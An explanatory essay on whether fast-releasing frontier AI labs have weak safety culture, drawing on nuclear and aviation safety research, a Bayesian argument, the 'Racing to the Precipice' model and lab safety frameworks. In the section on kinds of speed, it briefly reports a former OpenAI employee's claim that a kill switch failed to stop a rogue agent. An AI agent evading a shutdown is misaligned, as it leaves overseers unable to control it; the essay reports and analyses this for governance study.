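# Does a fast-releasing AI lab have a weak safety culture? What release speed shows about governance

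## Release speed, safety culture and the inference between them

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete partly on how often they release new models and features. These releases are public, but hardly any outsiders can observe how a lab decides that a model is safe enough to release. Journalists, customers and policymakers therefore tend to infer a lab's safety culture from its release speed. Safety culture is roughly the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people raise safety concerns and whether anyone acts on them.

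People most often take fast releases as a sign of carelessness. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its frontier launches. He resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote in the Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks the work needs. The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reported his criticism and OpenAI's reply: "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

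Other observers admire fast labs. In February 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson marvelled at Anthropic's "seemingly unstoppable productivity" in *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*. The company had about 2,000 employees and, by its own count, launched more than 30 products and features in January alone. Olson attributed this efficiency partly to "a mission-obsessed culture". The mission grew out of the founders' belief that OpenAI, their former employer, took safety too lightly.

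Neither writer infers safety culture from release speed alone. Robinson worked inside the company, so the launch calendar isn't his main evidence of carelessness. Olson takes the culture as given and uses it to explain the speed. Someone who has only the calendar might conclude that a lab which ships fast must be sloppy, or that it must be well run. Either conclusion rests on a doubtful premise about how speed and culture are related across labs. Before anyone can test that premise, both "speed" and "safety culture" need to be broken down into their parts.

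### From training run to public launch

To build a frontier model, developers first train a very large neural network to predict text, code and images, which takes weeks or months. The resulting network can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on worked examples, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results. This stage shapes the model's manner, many of its practical skills and its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. It also produces a series of slightly different candidate versions, so a test result on an early candidate may not hold for the version that is released.

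Staff then test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a network, and "red-team" it, which means attacking it on purpose to make it misbehave. Outside testers, such as government institutes or specialist nonprofits, may run their own tests. Someone with the authority to decide compares the results with the lab's frontier safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt, and approves or refuses the release. The lab describes the tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. Labs often release the model in stages, first to selected organisations, then to paying customers, and later to everybody else. After release, staff monitor the model for misuse and failure, and repair or withdraw it if they find a serious enough problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for laws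 under which frontier models, like aircraft, must pass technical testing and auditing, and the release of unsafe models is "blocked or reversed".

Almost nobody in the field objects to these steps in principle. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from labs, academia and civil society to rate 50 statements about what labs should do, and 51 replied. About 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, evaluate dangerous capabilities, red-team, commission third-party audits and monitor their systems in use. Lab employees agreed more strongly than academics, with a mean of 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. Because agreement is so broad, the list of steps is a poor way to tell labs apart. Labs will differ in how long each step lasts, who can stop the process, and whether anyone quietly skips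 part of it.

The proposal that labs treat updates like new models was among the items that drew the most disagreement in that survey, though only 13.7% of respondents disagreed. This matters when interpreting any count of launches. If updates don't have to go through the full set of tests, a lab can release often and run those tests rarely without breaking any rules.

The steps before a release can also overlap. Post-training may continue while testers work, and a lab's own staff may use a model long before it is approved for the public, so the launch date that outsiders see can come late in the model's working life. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" for this use by staff (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

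### Four kinds of speed

Release pace is how often a lab releases new models or major features to the public. Deployment capacity is how quickly the lab could release, monitor, fix or withdraw a system. The evaluation window is the time testers have with a near-final model before the release decision. Speed of repair, a part of deployment capacity, is the time between discovering a fault and fixing or withdrawing the system.

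People confuse release pace with the evaluation window more often than any other pair. A lab that launches a model every four weeks can test each one for longer than four weeks if it tests several at once. Little's law, from queueing theory, states that the number of items in a process equals the rate at which they pass through multiplied by the time each one spends inside. If every model gets 12 weeks of testing and one comes out every four weeks, three models are in testing at any moment (¼ × 12 = 3), and the lab needs enough testers and computers to run three programmes side by side. If it has enough for only one, the window shrinks to four weeks. Outsiders see the launch rate, but not how many models are in testing or how long each one stays there. A lab that launches once a year may have spent eleven months on training and a week on tests.

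What people count as a release also matters. A company that launches thirty products and features in a month has not trained thirty models. Most features raise fewer new safety questions than a new model does, but a feature that lets an existing model act on a user's files may matter more than a modest update to the model itself. Companies also commit to some launches less than others. Podcast Digest's *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else* summarises an interview with Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to that summary, nearly everything her team ships carries a "research preview" label, which warns users that the company may not support it for ever. The label is designed to let the team launch quickly by making it easier to withdraw a product later.

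A lab can release products quickly and still fail to stop one of its own systems, and OpenAI is an example. Robinson complains about how fast the company moves, but Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* also reports his complaint that a "kill switch" once failed to stop a rogue agent (an agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own). Halting a running agent is somewhat different from recalling a product from customers, and one failure doesn't establish that OpenAI is generally slow to intervene. Still, anyone judging the company's technical discipline by its smooth launches would have expected the switch to work.

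A lab can also release its best models slowly while having the full capacity to deploy them. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, cites an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic now doubt whether the public could safely be given the companies' strongest in-house models. According to the report, some of the debate is about keeping such models for internal use only. From outside, a lab that did this would look much like one that had nothing ready to release.

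### Safety culture and governance quality

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. The term spread before people agreed on what it meant, so INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists call INSAG-4. The report defines safety culture as whatever in an organisation's make-up and its people's outlook puts plant safety first and gives safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance". An organisation that gives every safety issue equal attention does not meet this definition, because trivial matters then crowd out grave ones.

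Speed was part of the concept of safety culture from the beginning. INSAG-4 describes a good operator as one whose safety policy overrides, when necessary, "the demands of production or project schedules", whose staffing lets people work "without undue haste or pressure", and whose bonuses do not depend on output alone. These criteria apply when a deadline conflicts with a safety finding, and they do not address an operator that works quickly without such a conflict.

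The group also predicted that everyone would respond to its description by insisting, "But this is what we do already". So it looked for tangible signs of intangible attitudes, such as whether staff follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available, whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens, and how managers talk to staff who worry about the delay when a safety problem holds up a reactor's restart. The IAEA has since moved to the phrase "culture for safety", and in its leaflet on the change it makes the same point, that investigators can see behaviour but have to interpret it to identify the assumptions people share. Release dates are less direct evidence of those assumptions than behaviour is, because they result from a great deal of behaviour, only some of it to do with safety.

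James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, explained why culture should matter so much in heavily protected systems. He compared the defences of a reactor or an airliner to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens only when the holes line up. Engineers spread the defences across the whole organisation, so one broken part or tired operator rarely breaches them all. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) argued that only something equally widespread can weaken every defence at once, and that culture is the most likely candidate. A poor culture makes errors more frequent and, worse, lets people leave known holes open.

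Reason equated a safe culture, for practical purposes, with an informed one, in which the people who run a system know its current weak points. They learn of these only if workers report mistakes and near misses, and workers report only if they trust the organisation to separate honest error from recklessness and punish only the recklessness. He called this last condition a just culture. Reason (2000) added that high-reliability organisations, which have fewer accidents than their hazards would suggest, stay "constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure".

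His sharpest criterion is what an organisation does about the faults it already knows, since every complex system also has faults that nobody has found, even where the culture is excellent. This criterion applies well to AI labs, because a team that has tested a frontier model properly will nearly always have found faults in it. A lab may launch with known faults because it has soundly judged them to be minor or because it habitually overlooks them, and the launch date doesn't show which.

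Reason distinguished between culture as something an organisation *is*, meaning its members' beliefs and values, and as something it *has*, meaning its structures, controls and policies. He and INSAG both included the two in safety culture because a safe plant needs both. For judging AI labs, it is more useful to separate them, because a lab can be strong on one and weak on the other. Here, "safety culture" means a lab's habits and priorities, and "governance quality" means how well its formal rules, decision rights and independent checks let safety findings change decisions.

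Robinson's testimony describes a lab with good safety rules and bad habits. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework, so he was unusually well placed to say if the rules were the problem. Instead, in passages of the Atlantic essay that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he blames culture and asks readers to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws". As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, replied that the core of this critique, the shortage of professional safety engineering, was "substantial and correct". Achiam had no obvious reason to concede this, so his agreement is real corroboration. It doesn't settle whether the rules were good, and on that point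 Robinson is judging his own work.

Chernobyl gives a clearer pair of cases. The test that destroyed the reactor required its operators to switch off safety systems. In Reason's account, the plant told the Nuclear Safety Committee in Moscow of its plans in January 1986, three months ahead, and the committee did nothing. The plant had followed the procedure for notifying a safety body, but the procedure failed because the industry had kept quiet about accidents for decades, so its overseers had never learned from any. Numerous other nuclear stations had good safety habits despite this poor governance. They had received the same proposal and declined it as too risky, although they belonged to the same secretive industry and had the same passive committee above them.

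Good habits can't always make up for a lack of time and equipment. Reason imagines an aircraft technician who must inspect a fuselage for cracks when the work stand is broken, he has no strong lights, the shift is short-handed and the plane is about to leave. He inspects it from the ground with a flashlight, thinking a poor check is better than none, and misses a crack. Reason puts most of the responsibility on the company. A conscientious tester at an AI lab with three days and no computing budget would be in much the same position.

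### Five explanations for a link, or for none

If someone ranked AI labs by release pace and by strength of safety culture, the two rankings might correlate positively, negatively or not at all. Each result would have more than one possible explanation.

| Explanation | What it claims | Safety culture to expect at fast labs |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | The demand for speed wears oversight down | Weaker |
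| Missing checks | A lab is fast because it leaves out safety steps | Weaker |
| Shared cause | Competence and good processes make an organisation both fast and safe | Stronger |
| Learning | Frequent release exposes problems early, so the lab gets safer | Stronger, after a delay |
| No link | Money, staff and product strategy set the pace | No different |

The pressure explanation is the oldest. Reason listed time pressure first among the forces that push different people into the same kinds of accident, ahead of cost-cutting and indifference to hazards. The IET, a British professional body for engineers, describes how this happens at work. People know of a dangerous practice but ignore it, because it has become customary or because a complaint would be unwelcome and would probably change nothing. On this account, a lab may have every check it needs on paper, but the staff who perform the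 checks learn to give the answer that keeps the release on schedule.

xAI's Grok is the stock example for the missing-checks explanation. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working on safety at OpenAI, called the release of a Grok model "utterly reckless" because it came without a public system card or signs of thorough safety evaluation. Barak was criticising a competitor, which calls for a little caution, but unpublished safety work is a bigger problem for the inference. The Vanguard's *Balancing Act* reports both his criticism and the recollections of Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, who wrote that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished. If one lab can do a lot of safety work and publish little of it, a missing document at another lab is only partial evidence of a missing test.

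Deadline pressure and missing checks would both produce a correlation between fast releases and weak safety culture, so a regulator couldn't tell from the correlation alone which one to address. They need different remedies. If pressure is the problem, the lab needs enough people to run its tests and release dates that can move when the tests find something. Another mandatory test would make matters worse, because the same tired staff would have to fit it in before the same deadline. If missing checks are the problem, the lab does need the extra test. Slowing its releases would achieve little by itself, because a lab that doesn't evaluate its models could wait three months and then release an unevaluated model.

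On the shared-cause explanation, the same virtues produce both speed and safety. As Podcast Digest summarises her account, Wu credits most of Anthropic's pace to clear goals, a repeatable launch routine, and a standing arrangement that lets engineers go ahead without a product manager's permission while other teams prepare an announcement by the next day. These practices may explain why Anthropic is fast, but none of them is about safety testing, so they leave open whether it is also careful. Dropping a permission step improves the process if the step added nothing, but removes a safeguard if it used to catch mistakes, and an engineer who no longer has to wait would not feel the difference.

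Competence can also make people overconfident. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with putting considerable effort into its culture and says the effort shows in conversation with the technical staff. He also reports meeting people there who expect to "muddle through" because they are better than their rivals at "operational excellence". These are one blogger's impressions, but Reason found something similar among the operators at Chernobyl, who had high status and a can-do attitude and were not afraid of a test that put their reactor in an unstable state.

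The learning explanation is the official rationale for what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as use reveals problems. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky extended this idea from products to safety policy. He argued that mature risk management might take decades, so labs should publish rough commitments early and improve them with experience. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His argument can be checked, because it works only if labs do improve their commitments, and he conceded in December 2024 that the companies had made few public revisions so far.

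Two people with OpenAI connections disagreed in public over whether iterative deployment had worked. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher there, said he regretted having helped to spread the phrase "iterative deployment". A current employee who posts as roon replied that it had been "a massive success" because, if models are now too dangerous to scale much further, everyone learned this from step-by-step release. Brundage then narrowed his complaint. He accepted learning things that only experience can teach, but objected to launches with flaws the lab already knew about, which speed up shipping without speeding up learning. That seems right, and it limits the explanation considerably. A count of releases doesn't show how much people learned from them, which depends on what the lab didn't know beforehand and whether anyone changes anything afterwards.

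If the no-link explanation is right, release speed isn't evidence about a lab's safety culture. French-Owen recalled that OpenAI's workforce tripled to more than 3,000 within a year and that a small team built Codex, its coding agent, in seven weeks. Growth and product bets like these could set a lab's pace whatever its attitude to safety. But a lack of correlation between speed and safety culture wouldn't prove that they are unrelated. Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, even within one lab, and if pressure weakens safety culture at fast labs about as much as competence strengthens it, the two effects cancel out.

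### What a launch calendar is worth as evidence

Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem in interpreting plant output. INSAG-4 lists plant availability, the share of time a plant is able to run, among its indicators of attention to safety. A badly maintained plant keeps breaking down, so one that runs steadily is probably well maintained. But shortly before the accident, the Chernobyl operators had won an award for delivering the most kilowatts to the grid. High output can therefore reflect either good maintenance or staff who are unwilling to stop the plant for any reason.

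Release speed is a reliable indicator of safety culture only if weak-culture and strong-culture labs differ in how often they release fast. Strong-culture labs may also tend to be fast, so it is not enough to show that weak-culture labs are. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the probability of the observation if the culture is strong, divided by its probability if the culture is weak. A ratio of 1 means that the observation carries no information. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more one should change one's mind.

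Take some invented figures. Suppose 60% of strong-culture labs are fast and 80% of weak-culture labs are fast. This is the pattern that the pressure and missing-checks explanations predict, and the gap is not trivial. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Now take a lab about which one knows nothing, so that a strong culture and a weak one seem equally likely, and learn that it is fast. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by the ratio:

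odds of a strong culture = (1 : 1) × 0.75 = 0.75 : 1

probability of a strong culture = 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43%

On these figures, learning that a lab releases quickly lowers the probability that it has a strong safety culture from 50% to 43%. Someone who says "they ship fast, so they must be careless" is right about the direction but greatly overstates the strength of the evidence. To lower the probability to 10%, strong-culture labs would have to be only one-ninth as likely as weak-culture labs to release quickly. If 80% of weak-culture labs are fast, fewer than 9% of strong-culture labs could be, which almost nobody who looks at the industry would believe.

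On the same figures, slowness is more informative than speed. If 60% of strong-culture labs and 80% of weak-culture labs are fast, then 40% and 20% are slow. Strong-culture labs are therefore twice as likely to be slow, and learning that a lab is slow raises the probability that it has a strong culture from 50% to 67%. The shift is larger because slow labs are rare in this made-up population, and a rarer observation can shift the probability further. In practice, slowness is a poor guide, since a lab may be slow because it is short of money or because it keeps its best models to itself.

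The 60% and 80% describe labs, so the ratio applies once per lab, however many quick launches the lab makes. Those launches share one budget and one product strategy, and once it is clear that the lab is fast, a tenth launch adds almost nothing. A critic who applied the ratio to each of ten launches would multiply the odds of a strong culture by 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 0.056, and would be overconfident in the resulting probability of roughly 5%. The same limit applies to arguments in Anthropic's favour, where Olson's thirty January launches are closer to one observation than to thirty.

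The percentages are the weakest part of the exercise. There are too few frontier labs to estimate "60% of strong-culture labs" by counting, so the figures have to come from somebody's judgement about which explanation is right. Someone who believes in the shared cause would swap them, so that 80% of strong-culture labs are fast and 60% of weak-culture ones are. The ratio becomes 1.33, and learning that the same lab releases fast raises the probability that it has a strong culture to 57%. Someone who finds the two sets of figures equally credible should average them. That gives 70% for both kinds of lab and a ratio of exactly 1, so for this person release speed is not evidence about culture until other evidence, such as staff surveys or published safety ratings, favours one explanation.

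## The argument that speed weakens oversight

Most people who distrust fast labs have the pressure explanation in mind. Step by step, their argument goes like this:

1. Rivals set the release date, because a lab that waits loses customers, staff and money to one that doesn't.
2. Some safety work needs calendar time, which extra people and computers can't replace.
3. When the date can't move, that work gives way.
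4. Shortcuts that cause no visible harm become normal, so the next launch starts from a lower standard.
5. A fast pace is therefore a sign of weak oversight.

The argument moves from premises about release dates to a conclusion about release speed. This leaves a gap, because a slow organisation can still be desperate to meet a date. But the premises need testing first.

### Do rivals set the date?

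People inside the labs largely agree that speed weakens oversight. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition for slower development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic, as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI are "gambling with our lives". OpenAI recognized the danger early. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), it expresses concern about a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to human-level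 AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it instead.

This kind of testimony is somewhat suspect because a lab that blames its rivals for its speed is also excusing itself. The labs' own rules are better evidence, and two of them now mention competitors.

The "marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that kind of capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that the other developer's release would already have raised the risk to the world, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce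 it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) repeats these conditions for a general audience, but Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

The conditions are real limits, though weaker than they look. OpenAI must stay "more protective" than its rival, so its minimum depends on how careful that rival is. The more danger the rival creates, the smaller any relaxation by OpenAI will seem, and the easier it becomes to conclude that the overall risk hasn't meaningfully changed. A separate passage, which doesn't repeat the conditions, lists the risk already present from other companies' models among the factors that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review panel, considers whenever it judges safeguards. The wording may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company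 was revising the framework.

Anthropic changed its policy more. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy included a commitment to pause. The company had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

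An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.
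- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's list of situations in which it promises to delay does not include a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation that worries people about speed. The contents page of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still lists an appendix on competitors.

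Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it says this hasn't happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that no company could meet alone. *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on the change, takes the competitive argument seriously but warns that a promise the company itself controls can become negotiable "precisely when it is most needed".

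Rivals influence how much safety a lab promises, but they don't dictate its release dates. Labs sometimes give up a planned date even though waiting puts them at a disadvantage. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September 2026 to concentrate on safety, despite losing ground to competitors.

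### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far this kind of pressure could go. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance draws evenly from the range 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

score = *c* − *s*

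and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions matter, because nobody else's AI gets built first.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with skimping on safety, and the less a weak team can catch up by skimping.

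Suppose two teams are competing, with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with total safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. Now one team cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises to about 51%, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which subtracts 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same for the same reason.

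This goes on until a further cut no longer pays. For a small cut ε, the gain is ε × *se*/µ and the cost is ε/*n*. The two are equal at

*s* = µ / (*en*)

or total safety, if the formula gives more than 1. In this example *s* is 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5. Neither team can now do better by changing its own choice alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, just as it had at the start. But the risk of disaster has gone from zero to 50%, and each team's expected payoff has halved to 0.25.

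This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the supposed race to human-level AI as such a dilemma, then disputes that racing is in anyone's interest. Fear of the disaster doesn't stop the teams if they would suffer it equally whoever caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point with a different model, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out when each side compares its options, leaving the fear of being beaten to decide the choice.

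Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. Weaker teams take more risk because that is their best chance of winning. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-placed team. If the leader took more precautions than this, the second-placed team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake.

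Their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

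Enmity always raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But Felstead adds that labs fear antitrust action if they cooperate, even on safety.

In this model, the danger is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble. That result may depend on each team making only one choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared danger, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. The two models have opposite implications for a regulator deciding whether labs should disclose their progress.

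The model's most important result for judging a particular lab is that the most capable team always wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions. When teams know only their own capability, safety rises with capability, up to the maximum, so no team is more careful than the winner. Someone who accepted every assumption of the model could conclude that racing makes the whole field more dangerous, but not that the fastest lab is the most dangerous one in it.

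### Does safety have to cost speed?

All of the danger in the model comes from the assumption that precautions slow a team down, which the model expresses as *c* − *s*. Without that assumption, teams would have no reason to skimp on precautions.

Several later models also assume that safety reduces speed, but change something else. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and move more slowly than those who don't, but only the careless developer bears the risk. In Armstrong's model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster harms every firm equally. This difference matters because a lab that would bear the harm alone has a selfish reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the loss of speed from safety testing an "alignment tax", and *Against racing to AGI* likewise makes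 it a central assumption that racers give up some safety for an advantage.

To relax the assumption within Armstrong's own model, suppose each unit of safety reduced speed by only half as much, so that the score was *c* − *s*/2. That would rank the teams exactly as doubling µ does, and the last row of the table shows the result for two bitter rivals. The risk falls from 50% to zero if they know nothing about their capabilities, and from 67% to 33% or 42% if they know more. So the objection that safety needn't reduce speed is too strong as it stands, but a modest cut in how much safety slows a team can greatly reduce the risk.

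The labs have given a few hints about how much safeguards burden them. Anthropic says that it unilaterally put its current safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons in place "at reasonable costs". Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% of compute as overhead, which is noticeable but manageable. Anthropic expects later safeguards to be much harder. It cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, in which the highest security standard is "currently not possible". If that is right, the negative effect of speed on oversight matters more as models improve.

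Some safety work may even be profitable. Training that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell, and customers will leave a product that keeps embarrassing them. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces encourage companies to take care over small risks and accidents involving their products, but that these incentives are much less adequate for catastrophes that fall on other people. He lists a race for market share among the distortions in frontier AI. The race model is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot will invent legal citations, but it is more useful for judging whether a lab will guard properly against bioweapons.

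### Safety work that takes calendar time

Labs can speed up much of their testing by spending money. OpenAI says it has built automated evaluations that "can keep up with this faster cadence" of model improvements, while experts continue to carry out slower "deep dives". It also expects many safeguards to carry over from one release to the next. A lab can reuse a well-tested safeguard without skipping anything, as long as it checks that the safeguard still works on the new model.

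Other safety work is hard to speed up. Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, a study that uses real laboratory work, to find out whether its models' knowledge of biology was dangerous. The results were ambiguous, in part because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A lab also can't do much to hurry outside experts. Under Anthropic's current policy, when outside experts review a risk report, they have 30 days to comment.

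Some safety work does need calendar time, but the wet-lab example supports a bigger change than critics of fast labs usually ask for. If a study outlasts a whole generation of models, postponing one launch by a month won't give it time to finish. The lab would have to wait for the study, adopt precautions before the result is in, or find a quicker kind of evidence. Anthropic says it chose the second option.

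Anthropic's testing schedule also provides a small piece of direct evidence that a tight timetable crowds out slow work. In October 2024 the company relaxed a safety deadline, requiring comprehensive assessments of its models every six months instead of every three. It had found that the shorter interval forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods.

### When the date cannot move

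OpenAI's shortened tests, which a later section covers, are the closest example of safety work being cut back to meet a deadline. The best-documented examples come from spaceflight and aviation, where investigators could read internal records and question the people involved.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain any.

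The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, examined the launch schedule closely. NASA had committed to launching a module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit one of the boosters. Managers chose not to class this as an anomaly that engineers had to resolve before the next flight. Instead, they asked for an analysis, then let its due date slip past Columbia's launch. The board concluded that the station date had influenced many decisions in the months before the accident, and that it may have influenced how managers handled both foam strikes. Nobody can show that the same managers would have asked for the pictures if the schedule had been looser.

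It is much clearer that a rival set the timetable for Boeing's 737 MAX. Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010 and began winning orders that Boeing had counted on. Boeing responded in 2011 by putting new engines on the old 737, which was quicker than designing a new aircraft. Two of the new planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor.

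In September 2020, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee reported that competition with Airbus had put Boeing's 737 MAX programme under great financial pressure, and that Boeing had tried hard to cut costs and protect the schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so Boeing's managers had a strong reason to present the plane as barely different from the earlier 737. In one early simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation of MCAS, which would have been catastrophic in a real flight. The staff found no evidence that Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this result.

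The FAA might have caught the problem itself, but it delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure. Schedule pressure and weak governance are hard to separate here, because the people facing the deadline acted for the regulator but worked for Boeing. Reviewers under OpenAI's framework are in a still weaker position, because the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

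### How shortcuts become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied an earlier shuttle accident in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, because hot gas had burned past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its boosters. Engineers first saw damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, so they investigated, worked out that the seal had a margin of safety, and accepted a small amount. As more flights came back with damaged seals, engineers accepted more damage. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected.

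Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. By her account, the managers involved in the Challenger launch mostly followed the rules. Pressure to fly had shaped what they considered normal long before the final decision, so they didn't feel they were trading safety for time. She rejected the common account that they knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

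This makes the fourth step of the argument more plausible and also harder to test. If Vaughan is right, an AI lab could drift a long way while every launch complied with its framework, and its staff could honestly say that nobody had rushed them. The number of releases matters here in its own right, because each launch that goes well despite a shortcut makes the shortcut look safer. (It is also another chance for the shortcut to fail visibly, which is where people who favour frequent release would disagree.)

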